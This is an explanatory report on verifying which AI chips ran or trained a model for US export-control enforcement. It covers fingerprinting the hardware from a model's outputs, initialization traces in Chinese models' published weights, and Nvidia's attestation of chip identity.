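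Logs can't establish whether the application needs controlled chips. It could have run on B200s every day for a year and still work on an uncontrolled chip. The Danish company would have to test that, and the result would depend on what it was willing to give up. DeepInfer runs on data center Blackwells and the Ascend 950, all of which are above the threshold, and ServerNews reports that DeepSeek plans no support for Nvidia's older Hopper design, which includes the H20. Running the model with DeepInfer therefore requires controlled chips, but enough H20s could probably run it with different software, perhaps more slowly or at a higher cost.

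Speed can make a chip necessary for one application and not for another. At DeepSeek's measured rates, a 10,000-token answer takes about 42 seconds on the unnamed competitor and 72 seconds on an Ascend. Someone waiting for a contract summary might not mind the extra 30 seconds, but a program that makes fifty such calls in a row would take 25 minutes longer on the Ascend. Exact repeatability is a stricter requirement. DeepInfer has two features that guarantee identical results when a user repeats a run with the same input, and they work only on Nvidia chips. If the Danish company's auditors insisted on exact repeatability and its host used DeepInfer, the host would need Nvidia chips, even though the same model runs on Huawei's.

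A customer of Claude can't run this kind of test, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. The customer can ask whether its application would work with a different model, but only Anthropic can find out whether Claude would run acceptably on uncontrolled chips.

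## An experiment in identifying the chip from a model's answers

If the Danish company's host lied about its chips and deleted its logs, the company would have only the model's answers as evidence. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's output can reveal the chip it runs on. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so a tester who knows the model and can run it on every candidate chip can often identify the one in use. The method applies to the chip running the model, not the one used to train it, though the training chip can also leave traces in the published weights.

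### Why two chips give different numbers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format for AI, has only seven bits for the fraction, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of 1/128 (0.0078125). The chip has to round everything else.

The order of additions can therefore change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

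(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078125

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027: 1.0016 rounds to 1, then 1.0027 rounds to 1

If the chip adds the two small numbers together first, they come to just over half a step, so the total rounds up when 1 is added. If it adds them to 1 separately, each is less than half a step and is rounded away. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same result.

A language model calculates almost every number by adding up thousands of products. A GPU splits each sum into parts and combines them in an order set by the kernel, a small program for one operation. The software library picks a kernel to suit the chip and the size of the matrices. That size depends on how many requests are in the batch, so a customer's numbers can change when other customers send requests at the same time. The software developer Willison, summarizing Thinking Machines' *Defeating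 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, calls this varying load the main reason that model services give different answers to the same prompt even with randomness turned off.

The circuits differ too. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 add up products with 24, 25 and 26 bits of precision, respectively. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues added 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005. The sum should be exactly 1, but an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905.

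*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) compared the sources of these differences. The number format mattered most, followed by the program that calculates attention, the chip model, and then batch size and other settings. So a provider can change the numbers more by changing its software than by changing its chips.

Such tiny differences affect the text only when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on an A100, an L40S and an H100, always choosing the most probable token. Changing the chip typically altered the ratio between the top two probabilities by about 6%. At about 1% of tokens, the most probable token led the second by 10% or less, so a long answer had many chances to diverge.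 Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the chips on 31% to 100% of problems. But it also differed in up to 25% of comparisons on a single GPU, only because the requests were batched differently.

### Two ways to look for the chip

Zhang and colleagues wanted to help a customer who pays for a model on an H100 and suspects that the provider is using a cheaper chip. They assumed the customer could rent every type of hardware the provider might have.

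The first method uses "border inputs". The tester repeatedly adjusts a picture's pixels until the same model labels it a cat on one chip and a dog on another. The tester then sends the picture to the provider and needs only the label that comes back. This worked for image recognition but not for language models, because text can't be adjusted in tiny steps and the search needs too much memory.

The other method uses logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each token. The tester asks the model for random words, which keeps the scores of many candidate tokens close together, and collects the 256 highest scores for each token. A program splits each score into its sign, exponent and fraction, and a classifier learns which bit patterns are typical of each configuration. Training takes about 60,000 tokens per configuration, or at most about $3 at the API prices that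 Zhang and colleagues assumed.

With full access, meaning that the testers knew the model and could run their own copy, the logit method gave these results for language models:

| Chips | What else varied | Configurations | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A6000, L40S | Number format, attention program | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| L40, A40 | Number format, attention program, division of work among chips | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
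| L40, A40 | The same, but the classifier had to name only the chip | 2 | 98.5% | 50% |
| AMD MI300X, H100, L40, A40 | Number format | 8 | 97.3% | 12.5% |
| AMD MI300X, H100, Amazon Inferentia | Number format | 6 | 96.4% | 16.7% |

The 83.9% is an average of two very different results. The classifier recognized all nine BF16 configurations every time, but it recognized the FP16 ones only 64% to 74% of the time. FP16 is also a 16-bit format but has three more bits of precision, so it probably leaves smaller rounding differences to detect. The 83.9% measures how often the classifier identified the whole configuration, so an answer that named the right chip but the wrong attention program would count as wrong.

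In the tests on image models, the logit method always distinguished an A100 from an RTX 8000, but Zhang and colleagues scored it on the same images they had used to train the classifier. Neither method could distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, an Nvidia GPU of the same generation. Asking more questions can't distinguish chips that produce identical bits.

Results were much weaker when the testers didn't know the model and had to train the classifier on other models. For language models, Zhang and colleagues tested this only across four number formats, not across different chips. Accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the testers still needed the output probabilities. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a customer could find out which of Anthropic's several kinds of chip produced an answer from Claude.

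### Identifying the chip from text alone

Many services don't return probabilities, so Wimbauer and colleagues used only the text. They ran three open models on 30 combinations of serving software and chip (H100, A100 or L4). Some prompts were yes-or-no questions, and others required the model to recall a rare string of characters, find a number in a long text or repeat a sentence 100 times. A classifier then matched the pattern of answers to a configuration it had seen in training.

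At temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable token, the classifier named the right GPU every time, and about 100 prompts were enough. This is a considerable advance on the 2024 work. But higher temperatures, which are common in chatbots, make the choice of tokens more random. Accuracy in naming the GPU fell to 78% at temperature 0.3, 59% at 0.6 and 58% at 0.9, against 33% for guessing. These figures already combine 50 answers to each prompt, and accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 answers, so collecting more would not help much.

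The tester also has to match the provider's settings. With a batch size absent from the training data, accuracy at temperature zero was 97%, 85% or 68%, depending on the model. When the classifier was trained at the wrong temperature, accuracy was 34% to 42%, hardly better than guessing. Wimbauer and colleagues consider the method infeasible for proprietary systems such as OpenAI's, because an outsider can't build the reference copies.

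### Checking the model instead of the chip

Other researchers want to verify that a provider runs the model it sells, and for them differences between chips are a nuisance. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the provider and the checker use the same random seed, so that more than 98% of their tokens match. It can detect within 300 tokens that a provider has compressed the weights to four bits, but it deliberately accepts answers from both A100s and H200s as honest. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) similarly proposes proofs that tolerate small numerical differences. A certificate from one of these methods therefore shouldn't count as evidence about hardware.

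A provider that cheats only occasionally can be hard to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for providers that send some requests to a different model. When one provider sent a tenth of its requests to the previous release of the same model, the test detected this 33% to 69% of the time with 200 requests, and 62% to 93% with 400. Moving a tenth of the requests to another chip while keeping the same model would presumably be harder to detect.

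Making answers repeatable can help or hinder identifying the chip. Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a widely used serving program. These kernels make identification easier because they remove the noise from other customers' requests but leave the differences between chips. However, they can slow serving, and *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in the throughput of Llama 3 models on H100s with SGLang's deterministic mode.

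Cooper and colleagues went further and fixed the order of additions across chips. Their software avoids the tensor cores, the specialized matrix circuits whose arithmetic varies between generations. The main matrix calculations then gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100. The text was the same on all three chips in 11 of 12 tests, and in the remaining test it differed on one problem. This method would defeat a tester who sees only text. A tester with precise probabilities might still recognize the H100, because its attention calculations left tiny differences at about 90% of tokens. Few providers would give up the tensor cores for ordinary traffic, but a provider that wanted to hide its chips might.

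### What a regulator could prove

BIS can impose a civil penalty if a violation is more likely than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose BIS tests 1,000 hosts that say they use no controlled chips, and 20 of them are lying. With the 98.5% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues achieved for the L40 and A40, the test would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 15 honest hosts. A positive result would be right only 57% of the time, barely enough for a civil case. To flag only one honest host, the test would need an error rate of about 0.1%.

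| Test | Error rate | Reduction needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities visible, all configurations known (L40 or A40) | 1.5% | 15-fold |
| Text only, temperature zero, unfamiliar batch size | 3% to 32% | 30- to 320-fold |
| Text only, temperature 0.9 | 42% | 420-fold |
| Text only, wrong temperature in training | 58% to 66% | About 600-fold |
| Unknown language model | No test on chips | Unknown |

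(The table assumes the worst case, in which every mistake about an honest host points to a controlled chip.)

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wimbauer and colleagues tested the pair that matters most for the law, the controlled H100 and the uncontrolled H20, so better accuracy on the chips they did test would not be enough. Both the H100 and the H20 use Nvidia's Hopper design, so they may be as hard to separate as the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. The H20 has fewer active processing units, so the library might choose different kernels and leave a detectable difference, but someone would have to show that a classifier can tell the two apart with an error rate near 0.1%. The classifier would also need a way to answer "none of these" when a host uses a chip missing from the reference set.

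Reference runs go out of date as well. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. An investigator who didn't know the host's version might mistake an update for a new chip. Differences can also come from the date, which Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes. When Cooper and colleagues ran a comparison across midnight, up to 37.6% of the answers differed between GPUs that otherwise agreed. Zhang and colleagues point out that a host could also try to avoid detection by adding a little random noise to its probabilities.

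The method is more useful when the provider cooperates. Cankaya lists what the provider would have to record: the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. An auditor can then rerun a random sample of the work and check that every bit matches. If 0.1% of the records were false, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. The auditor doesn't need the same GPU, because Cankaya's program reproduces the arithmetic of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 on ordinary processors. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a similar reconstruction of Nvidia's tensor cores. So far Cankaya has tested the program on only one small model, and not on training or other makers' chips. Some kernels for compressed models also add numbers in an unpredictable order, which rules out an exact match.

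An exact match would be strong evidence that the provider reported its configuration truthfully, but it wouldn't conclusively prove which chip was used, because an ordinary processor can produce the same bits, though far too slowly for a busy service. A match also can't identify a particular machine. Cankaya got identical results from different A100s at two cloud companies, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) also treats these deviations as characteristic of a GPU model, not an individual GPU. To apply the November 2026 rule, BIS would still have to find out whether the H100 was in Virginia or Johor, and whether the customer had access to eight of them or 800.

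## Hardware traces in the published weights of Chinese models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can search them for signs of the hardware used, without the provider's help. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, searched the weights of open models from several Chinese developers. In a November 12, 2026 report, he concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had created six recent models on Nvidia's export-controlled Blackwell chips. He calls the method "checkpoint forensics" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights), according to Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*.

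Identifying a chip from a model's answers relies mainly on rounding. DePue relied instead on the number of processing units in a chip, which affects how the chip sets a model's initial weights.

### How the number of processing units affects the weights

Before training can adjust a model's weights, a developer has to give each one a starting value, a step called initialization. The values are usually small random numbers, because weights that started out equal would tend to change in the same way. Software produces them with a generator, a formula that turns one number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed and settings always give the same sequence. In *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, Mahadik (2026) identifies the generator in this case as Philox. PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, runs Philox on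 the GPU.

To save time, PyTorch divides the work among many threads that run in parallel, each with its own sequence of random numbers. The number of threads depends on how many streaming multiprocessors, or processing units, the GPU has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* gives the number of units in each type of chip and says that each unit runs 2,048 threads for large sets of weights.

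| Chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H800, H200) | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The thread count determines where each random number ends up. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, repeats a simplified example from DePue's report. If 48 threads share the job, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If only 40 share it, the first thread puts the same three numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. Filling in a few more positions shows where the two arrangements differ:

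| Position | With 48 threads | With 40 threads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread 1, first number | Thread 1, first number |
| 40 | Thread 40, first number | Thread 40, first number |
| 41 | Thread 41, first number | Thread 1, second number |
| 49 | Thread 1, second number | Thread 9, second number |
| 97 | Thread 1, third number | Thread 17, third number |

The first 40 positions are identical, so they can't be used to tell how many threads there were. From position 41 onward, the same seed gives different arrangements. Likewise, an H100 and a B300 with the same seed would produce the same first 270,336 values in a block of weights and then diverge. A single block in a large model can hold hundreds of millions of values, so plenty of evidence remains. An investigator can try different seeds and thread counts until one combination reproduces the values in the file.

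This works only if some starting values survive training. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and some of those tokens never appear in the training text, so training may leave their rows unchanged. Other weights change but stay weakly correlated with their starting values, which an investigator can detect by comparing many of them.

### The search and the physical test

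DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout. A search that large will produce some fairly good matches by chance. DePue estimated that the best of these would score about 8 sigma, or eight standard deviations above the average for random matches. If random scores follow a bell curve, the chance that any of six trillion would exceed 8 sigma is about 0.4%. According to Kasanmascheff, the best scores for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. DePue also checked the settings he found against weights he had left out of the search.

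DePue then ran unmodified PyTorch on real chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the fullest breakdown of the results. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he selected 469 rows of weights. A B300 reproduced 445 of them bit for bit. Another 16 were highly correlated with the B300's values, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. An H100 reproduced none.

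The result was reversed for the older DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek has said it trained on Hopper chips. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 starting values that had survived in V3, and the B300 did not. Both DeepSeek models used the same seed, so the seed can't explain why each matched a different chip. Changing the seed by one broke the matches.

DePue also rented a GB200 and reproduced 13 surviving rows of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on it. Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) describes the match as a very high correlation, which is slightly weaker than a bit-for-bit match.

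DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. The bit-for-bit match is much stronger evidence for V4-Flash, because hundreds of long rows of numbers wouldn't match by accident. The 24 models are more useful for judging whether developers usually initialize a model on the same kind of chip they train it on.

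### Nvidia or AMD

The six models fall into two groups, according to their number of processing units:

| Model | Developer | Units | Matching Nvidia chips | Reproduced on a real Blackwell | AMD ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 148 | B200 or B300 | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 148 | B200 or B300 | Not reported | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Not reported | No |
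| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Not reported | No |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Not reported | No |

DePue found only one alternative to Blackwell, AMD's MI300X. The chip normally has 304 compute units, AMD's equivalent of Nvidia's processing units, but a user can limit a program to some of them. DePue tested a real MI300X with 148 and then 152 units active, and it reproduced both layouts.

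Kasanmascheff distinguished Nvidia chips from AMD chips by a small difference in their arithmetic. Even with the same seed and layout, the two makers' chips sometimes produce slightly different starting values. He reports that V4-Flash had 377 surviving values for which the two makers' results differed. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them. This is convincing evidence that an Nvidia chip initialized V4-Flash.

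The test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, because the developer would have had to give every chip in the initializing cluster the same unusual setting. This argument is somewhat weaker for the four models with 152 units, since 152 is half of 304 and a user might have a reason to split a chip in two. But a developer training a very large model would gain little from halving its chips and would have to coordinate twice as many parts.

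The United States controls both makes, but the distinction matters legally. The MI300X has the same peak speed as AMD's MI325X and slower memory, so like the MI325X it falls within the limits that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case licensing to China. None of the four Blackwell types does. A developer with AMD chips might therefore have obtained them under a license. For the Blackwells, The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that DePue's report found no reported US licenses for these companies.

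The method can't distinguish a B200 from a B300, or a GB200 from a GB300, because the chips in each pair have the same number of units. Determining whether the chip is controlled doesn't require this distinction, since all four have a TPP far above 4,800.

The H100, H800 and H200, all Hopper chips, leave the same pattern in a model's published weights. Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s to China until October 2023, and BIS has considered licenses for H200s since January 2026, so that pattern can't be used to distinguish a chip that a Chinese company bought legally from a smuggled H100. The H20, also a Hopper chip, has fewer working units than the others, so it should leave a different pattern.

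### Where the weights came from and where training happened

The trace comes from the chip that set the starting weights. Initialization takes very little time compared with training, and a developer can copy the weights to other machines before training starts. DePue's report, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, says the match "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". The report also makes a stronger headline claim that the four companies "are using that hardware to create their AI models", as Claburn quotes it in *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*.

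It is reasonable to infer that a model was trained on the same kind of chip that initialized its weights. A training program normally initializes the weights on the machines that will do the training, and moving them to a different kind of chip would take extra work for no obvious technical benefit. The 24 models with disclosed hardware also support this inference, though developers that announce their hardware have little reason to mislead anyone about it and may not be typical.

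If a developer switched chips after initialization, it probably trained the model on another Nvidia chip, such as an H200, rather than a Chinese one. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese labs often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them for pre-training, the long first phase in which a large model learns from general text.

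A model can also inherit its trace from an earlier model. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so the matching patterns in the two models may come from a single initialization. The six models therefore represent at most five separate initializations.

Inheritance could also mislead an investigator about who used the chip. Suppose a Danish startup downloads DeepSeek-V4-Flash, trains it further on H100s and publishes the result. The new model would probably still contain the B200 or B300 pattern, even though the startup never used a Blackwell chip. Comparing the new weights with DeepSeek's would reveal the connection, but this check only works when the original model is public.

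A model can have traces from two generations of chips. Mahadik reports that Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights with a Hopper pattern, but that a small part of the model has a pattern matching the B200 or B300. Moonshot may have added that part later on newer machines. Someone who examined only the older part would have missed the traces of the newer chips.

### Models with no trace and models with a Hopper trace

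The method needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or any other model whose weights are private. It also doesn't work on every open model. DePue found no such pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek serves on both Huawei's Ascend 950 and another company's chip. The absence of a pattern doesn't reveal what hardware DeepSeek used, so it could have initialized the model on any chip, including a Blackwell.

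In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (February 2026), a senior US official said Washington believed DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from its forthcoming model. DeepSeek released V4 in April, and V4-Flash still contained hundreds of intact rows. But developers now know what investigators look for, so the method may become less useful.

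For many models, a trace is the only public clue to the hardware. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, found no recoverable public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it analyzed.

Models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun had Hopper patterns. A company whose model has such a pattern may still have Blackwells, because the pattern is evidence only about that model's weights. Tencent, for example, reportedly gained access to thousands of Blackwells through Datasection, but it may use them to run finished models, to train recommenders or to develop something it hasn't released.

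### How many chips the models needed

Press accounts of DePue's study give very different GPU counts, mostly because they refer to different models. Kasanmascheff gives an estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells running for six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. Fakti.bg gives about 4,500 for Kimi K3, about 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for the five main training runs together. These figures are compatible. Subtracting V4-Flash, V4-Pro and K3 from the total leaves roughly 3,000 to 3,500 chips for the models from MiniMax and Ant Group.

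DePue estimated the numbers rather than reading them from the traces. He estimated the computation from each model's size and the amount of training data, then divided it by the speed of the type of chip that initialized the model, assuming that the same type also did the training. For V4-Flash, he assumed that the chips achieved 35% of their rated speed. DeepSeek would have needed twice as many chips to finish in the same time if they ran at half that speed, or half as many if training took twice as long. DePue's wider range is 250 to 4,500 GPUs, and The Vanguard USA reports that he and his colleagues are not confident in their estimates.

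A range that wide wouldn't settle a legal question about quantity. At the low end, 250 B200s have about 9 million aggregate TPP, which is below the 12 million threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule, but 250 B300s have about 13.5 million, which is above it. The trace in V4-Flash can't be used to distinguish the two chips.

DePue's report assumes a price of about $70,000 per GPU, based on a Wall Street Journal report that 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, buying K3's 4,500 chips would cost about $315 million. But Moonshot may have rented them. Renting 4,500 chips for two and a half months would cost only about $25 million at $3.10 per chip-hour, the rate implied by one of Datasection's contracts.

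### Checks by other researchers

Accounts also differ on whether the code is public. Kasanmascheff writes that DePue offers reviewers his reproduction scripts, the selected rows and the test outputs on request, while Soha says the code is public. Soha cites a November 14 analysis by New Runtime, which found a public repository with data for five sets of weights, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. Both accounts may therefore be right, and the scripts for the tests on real chips may be among the materials that reviewers have to request.

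DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results, but he hasn't named them. According to the analysis Soha cites, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs by mid-November. An outside group could do so fairly easily for V4-Flash, because the weights are public and cloud companies rent out both B300s and H100s. It would need DePue's seed and his list of rows, but not DeepSeek's cooperation.

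The Vanguard USA found no comment from the four Chinese developers. Nvidia had dismissed earlier reports of smuggling as "far-fetched", but was not responding to this study.

### What a trace can prove in law

For V4-Flash, the trace is strong evidence that someone used a controlled chip to set the starting values. If other researchers reproduced the B300 result, DeepSeek would find this hard to dispute in court. But using a controlled chip is not a violation on its own. BIS would also have to prove facts such as where the chip was, when the developer used it and who supplied it, and the weights don't contain those facts.

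Location makes the biggest legal difference. The official who spoke to Reuters in February said that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, where it was illegal to send them without a license. A White House official alleged in July that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand. The patterns in V4-Flash and K3 fit the chips in these allegations, but they would be the same wherever the chips were.

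Both routes are plausible. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* cites estimates by Epoch AI that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination, and that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators over the same period. Those figures cover more than Blackwells, so they can't show how likely a particular model is to have come from a smuggled chip.

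All six models existed before BIS's rule on remote access took effect in November, because DePue published his report a week earlier. The new license requirement doesn't apply to their initialization. A later model's release date would show only the latest time the developer could have used the chip. For example, a company could publish a model in 2027 that it had lawfully initialized in Malaysia in mid-2026.

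BIS might instead rely on its older requirement for chips exported "for" a company headquartered in China. A trace could help link a Chinese developer to a Blackwell chip. But if the developer used the chip remotely, BIS would have to show that the developer used more than half of a data center's computing power. The trace alone couldn't show this, because it could also come from a single rented server.

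Even if BIS proved that someone had exported the chips illegally, the developer might not be responsible. The exporter could be a server maker or an intermediary that the developer never dealt with. General Prohibition 10 also covers companies that use such a chip, but only if they know of the violation, and a pattern in the weights is not evidence that the developer knew.

BIS could use a trace more directly to test a statement. Suppose a Chinese developer tells BIS in a license application that it has never used Blackwells, then publishes a model with the B300's pattern and arithmetic. Unless the developer had built on someone else's weights, the trace would be good evidence that the statement was false. Making a false statement to BIS is a violation in itself, so BIS wouldn't need to know where the chip was.

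The same trace would be weaker evidence against a data center operator. If an operator in Johor had told its server supplier that the developer used only H20s there, the statement could still be true, because the developer might have used the B300 somewhere else. The supplier would still have good reason to ask for the rental contract and scheduler logs before shipping more chips. BIS could also use a trace to decide whose records to request. But even a perfect match wouldn't by itself support a civil penalty for illegal export, because it doesn't show that the chip was more likely than not in China.

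## Nvidia attestation: asking the chip to identify itself

Attestation can identify an individual chip, while a pattern in a model's weights can show that someone used a Blackwell chip but not which one or where it was. The chip signs a statement about its identity and software with a key tied to a secret Nvidia put in the chip at the factory, and a remote party checks the signature. Nvidia built this for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. The same keys could help a regulator find out which chips a data center has.

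### From a burned-in key to a signed report

Ordinary software gets a GPU's name from the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the chip, and the operator can falsify that name. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in ordinary operation, administrators can even change the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings.

Nvidia has published few details of its alternative, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it by intercepting traffic between an H100 and its software and comparing that traffic with Nvidia's patents. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip, and only a security processor on the chip can use it. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature made with the secret key, so the chip can prove it holds the secret key without revealing it. When the chip starts, it combines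 the secret key with measurements of its firmware (its built-in software) to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports.

A signature alone doesn't show that Nvidia made the chip, because anyone can generate a key pair. Nvidia therefore uses a chain of five certificates. The top one is Nvidia's root certificate, and each of the others is signed with the key of the one above it. In descending order, those four cover the chip model, Nvidia's provisioning system, the individual chip and the attestation key. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, since a dishonest host could supply a false one with a false chain beneath it. It also checks with an Nvidia server that none of the certificates has been revoked.

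An operator could still save a genuine report and keep presenting it after selling the chip. To prevent this, the verifier starts each check by sending a new random number, called a nonce, which the chip must include in the signed report. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a nonce mismatch as one reason a check can fail.

The report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short fingerprint) of some part of the chip's firmware or configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. If any value doesn't match, the chip fails the check.

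If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine Nvidia chip of a certain model, with firmware that Nvidia recognizes, answered after the verifier sent its challenge. The model determines the chip's TPP. To distinguish chips that share a design, such as the H100 and the uncontrolled H20, the verifier may also need the firmware version.

### What a valid report leaves open

An attestation report contains no information about the customer or the job. A provider could say that it runs a Chinese company's jobs on H20s and produce a valid report from a real H20, while actually running the jobs on an H100 in the next rack.

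Attestation is also better at showing that a chip is present than that it is absent. An operator who wants to appear below the threshold of 12 million TPP could present 300 B200s and leave another 300 out of the check. Every report would be genuine. In a smuggling case, the operator instead has to account for every chip it bought. Each chip has its own key, so the operator can't present 300 chips as 600. An inspector with a list of the chips Nvidia sold can look for any that don't return a report.

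The procedure also depends on Nvidia, which issues the certificates and reference values and has a commercial interest in selling the chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a method that needs no keys from the maker and identifies a GPU by small differences in its memory timing.

### Tying a job to the chip

A confidential virtual machine can do much to link a job to the chip it runs on. The server's main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the provider's software never has. The processor also signs its own report, called a quote, which contains a fingerprint of the software loaded into the virtual machine. The GPU then joins this protected area. On an H100, the GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect the traffic between them.

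According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds. The provider can't quietly move the work to another GPU because that GPU wouldn't have the keys. Intel runs a service that checks the quote from an Intel processor, has Nvidia's service check the GPU, and returns both results in one signed token.

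Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the commands it receives but not all the information about them, so the host can observe some of the activity. They reported this to Nvidia.

The customer also has to make sure that its data goes to the machine it checked. In one method NVIDIA describes, a verifier releases a secret, such as the key to an encrypted program, only after checking the evidence. If the customer encrypts its model's weights, a machine that hasn't passed the check can't run the model. Another method binds the report to a session. The virtual machine creates a key for its encrypted connection with the customer and puts the key's fingerprint in its signed quote. If the fingerprint matches the key at the other end of the connection, the customer is talking to the machine it checked.

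Both methods satisfy the customer at the time but leave little for a regulator to examine a year later. To provide that evidence, software inside the virtual machine could sign a record of each job, with the start and end times, the chips' identities, a fingerprint of the customer's program and an account number. A regulator could then add up the chip-hours without relying on the operator's ordinary logs. Numbering the records would make it harder for the operator to withhold one unnoticed.

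Someone would have to review the software that writes these records, since a signature on a false record is still valid. Only someone with a copy of a program can identify it from its fingerprint, and an account number doesn't show who owns the customer. The record would therefore be strong evidence of which chips ran a job and for how long, but not of who the job was for.

### Shared chips and managed services

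These methods work best when a customer rents a whole GPU, as in the tests by Gu and colleagues. Google Cloud lists three kinds of Nvidia evidence that its confidential computing service accepts, for single GPUs, several GPUs and GPUs with protected connections. None is specifically for part of a GPU. If an operator splits an H100 among seven customers, the burned-in key still belongs to the whole chip. Seven reports could show the same chip identity without showing how much of the chip each customer had. The regulator would have to get that from the operator's partition settings, and would want a signed copy.

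A pool like Alibaba's is even harder to verify, because eight or more GPUs can contribute to one answer. The pool's scheduler would also have to run in protected software and sign a record of which chips handled which request. Otherwise, the customer would have valid reports from eight chips but only the operator's word that those chips did the work.

The customer of a managed service can't send a challenge to the chip. Anthropic could pass on a report from one of the servers that run Claude, but the customer would need proof that its own request went to that server. Anthropic could provide this by ending the customer's encrypted connection inside the attested virtual machine. The load balancer would then have to route the request without reading it, and the customer would have to repeat the check whenever its requests moved to another server. Nvidia's certificates cover only Nvidia's chips,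 so Anthropic would need separate arrangements for its TPUs and Trainium chips.

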